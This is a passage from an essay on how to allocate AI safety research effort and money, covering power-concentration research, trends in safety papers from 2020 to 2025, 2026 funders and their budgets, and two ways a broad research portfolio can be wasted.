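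Researchers who study power concentration try to work out which laws, inspections and purchasing rules would stop a small group from using AI to take control. A government might not want to fund a study of its own surveillance, and an AI company might not want to investigate how its executives could seize power. General warnings about tyranny would be useless, because legislators need wording for a bill and procurement officers need a test that a supplier can fail.

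Power concentration and independent evaluation look like the best choices for an outside funder, because the results could be useful whether economic transformation or general AI agents come first, and companies are badly placed to do the work. A researcher inside a developer should often instead study the internal workings of unreleased models or how they generalise, because few outsiders have the access to do so.

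### Where the papers and the money go

Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and their subjects changed:

| Subject | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 56% | 33% |
| Robustness, defence and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agency and decisions) | 18% | 1% |

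The number of papers grew even where the share fell. Multiplying these percentages by the total number of papers each year gives an increase from about 20 papers to more than 400 for interpretability, and from about 6 to about 13 for agent foundations. Research moved towards faults in systems people were already using, as Shlegeris's argument would predict. It also relied heavily on tests that need no human participants. Silva found that 94% of safety papers used automated measures and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly. Conference papers leave out most policy work and everything companies keep private, so they can't show how the whole field is divided.

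Interpretability work in 2025 did not match the reasoning above very well. Arb Research lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, which breaks a model's activity into separate concepts, and 33 on reverse engineering, but only 3 on the pragmatic approach. The count excludes misuse, policy and resilience.

The best overview of AI safety funding is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest whose figures are often estimates. It describes Coefficient Giving as by far the largest funder and forecasts that its AI safety grants will more than double this year. The sums below come from the bulletin, EconoTimes' report on Britain, and Astralis Foundation's call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*. They cover different periods and purposes.

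| Funder | Planned or announced in 2026 | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion across all causes | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and effects on young people, besides causes outside AI |
| UK government | £415 million | Four security programmes, including large sums for cyber defence |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million | Preventing misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems |
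| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million to $40 million | Mostly existential risk from AI, including efforts to restrict it |
| Astralis Foundation | About $10 million | How countries other than the US and China can make AI safer |

None of these sources breaks down funding by research agenda. Still, governments and companies, as well as foundations, now fund defence against misuse, while the Astralis programme, among the closest to research on how power is distributed, is small. A planner could reasonably direct new money to work on power concentration and trustworthy reasoning tools rather than to general misuse defence, except where a particular defence, such as DNA screening, still lacks a sponsor. Coefficient Giving evidently sees gaps too, since its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

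Funding could also disappear when researchers have the most time to use it. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that major donors have much of their wealth tied to AI companies. Those companies could collapse in value during a long slowdown in AI. One person he consulted suggested that safety funding would matter less in that case. That may be true of emergency work, but slow progress would give a ten-year theoretical project or a long study of institutions time to produce useful results. A funder who wants such work to survive can pay for several years in advance or keep a reserve outside AI shares.

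### Two ways to waste a broad portfolio

The earlier rule for dividing a budget assumed that each extra dollar does at least some good. But a research project may need a minimum amount of work before anyone can use its results. Suppose a team has 12 researcher-years and each of the seven agendas needs 4 to produce a usable result. If the team splits its time equally, each agenda gets about 1.7 researcher-years and none is finished. The team could instead finish three agendas. A small team should therefore specialise, and the field as a whole or a large foundation should cover the full range of agendas.

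Old commitments make this choice harder. *A genealogy of AI safety* describes how researchers rarely abandon a research direction, so new ones such as evaluations are added to the old ones. A funder can agree at the start to move its money elsewhere if a direction hasn't produced a specific result by a set date.

The other error is to call an agenda robust because it is too vague to fail. "Understanding AI better", for example, doesn't commit anyone to finding anything in particular, so it sounds useful in every scenario. A planner can ask the researchers who would use a result in each scenario and which decision it would change. If the answers are always "policymakers" and "better decisions", the researchers have not yet answered the first of the three questions.

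Pressing researchers for a concrete use can discourage ambitious work. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complained that jobs and funding already push safety researchers away from it. Shlegeris replied that work on reverse-engineering models had probably been bad for the field, because its researchers could have done more useful work instead. He wished they had either turned to practical problems sooner or described their progress towards ambitious goals much more carefully.

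He did not object to ambition itself, and said he was glad that the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical group, had pursued its work. One theoretical agenda in Arb Research's review is to predict when an unfamiliar input will make a model behave in an extreme way. This work may take many years, but other researchers can compare each prediction with what the model does.
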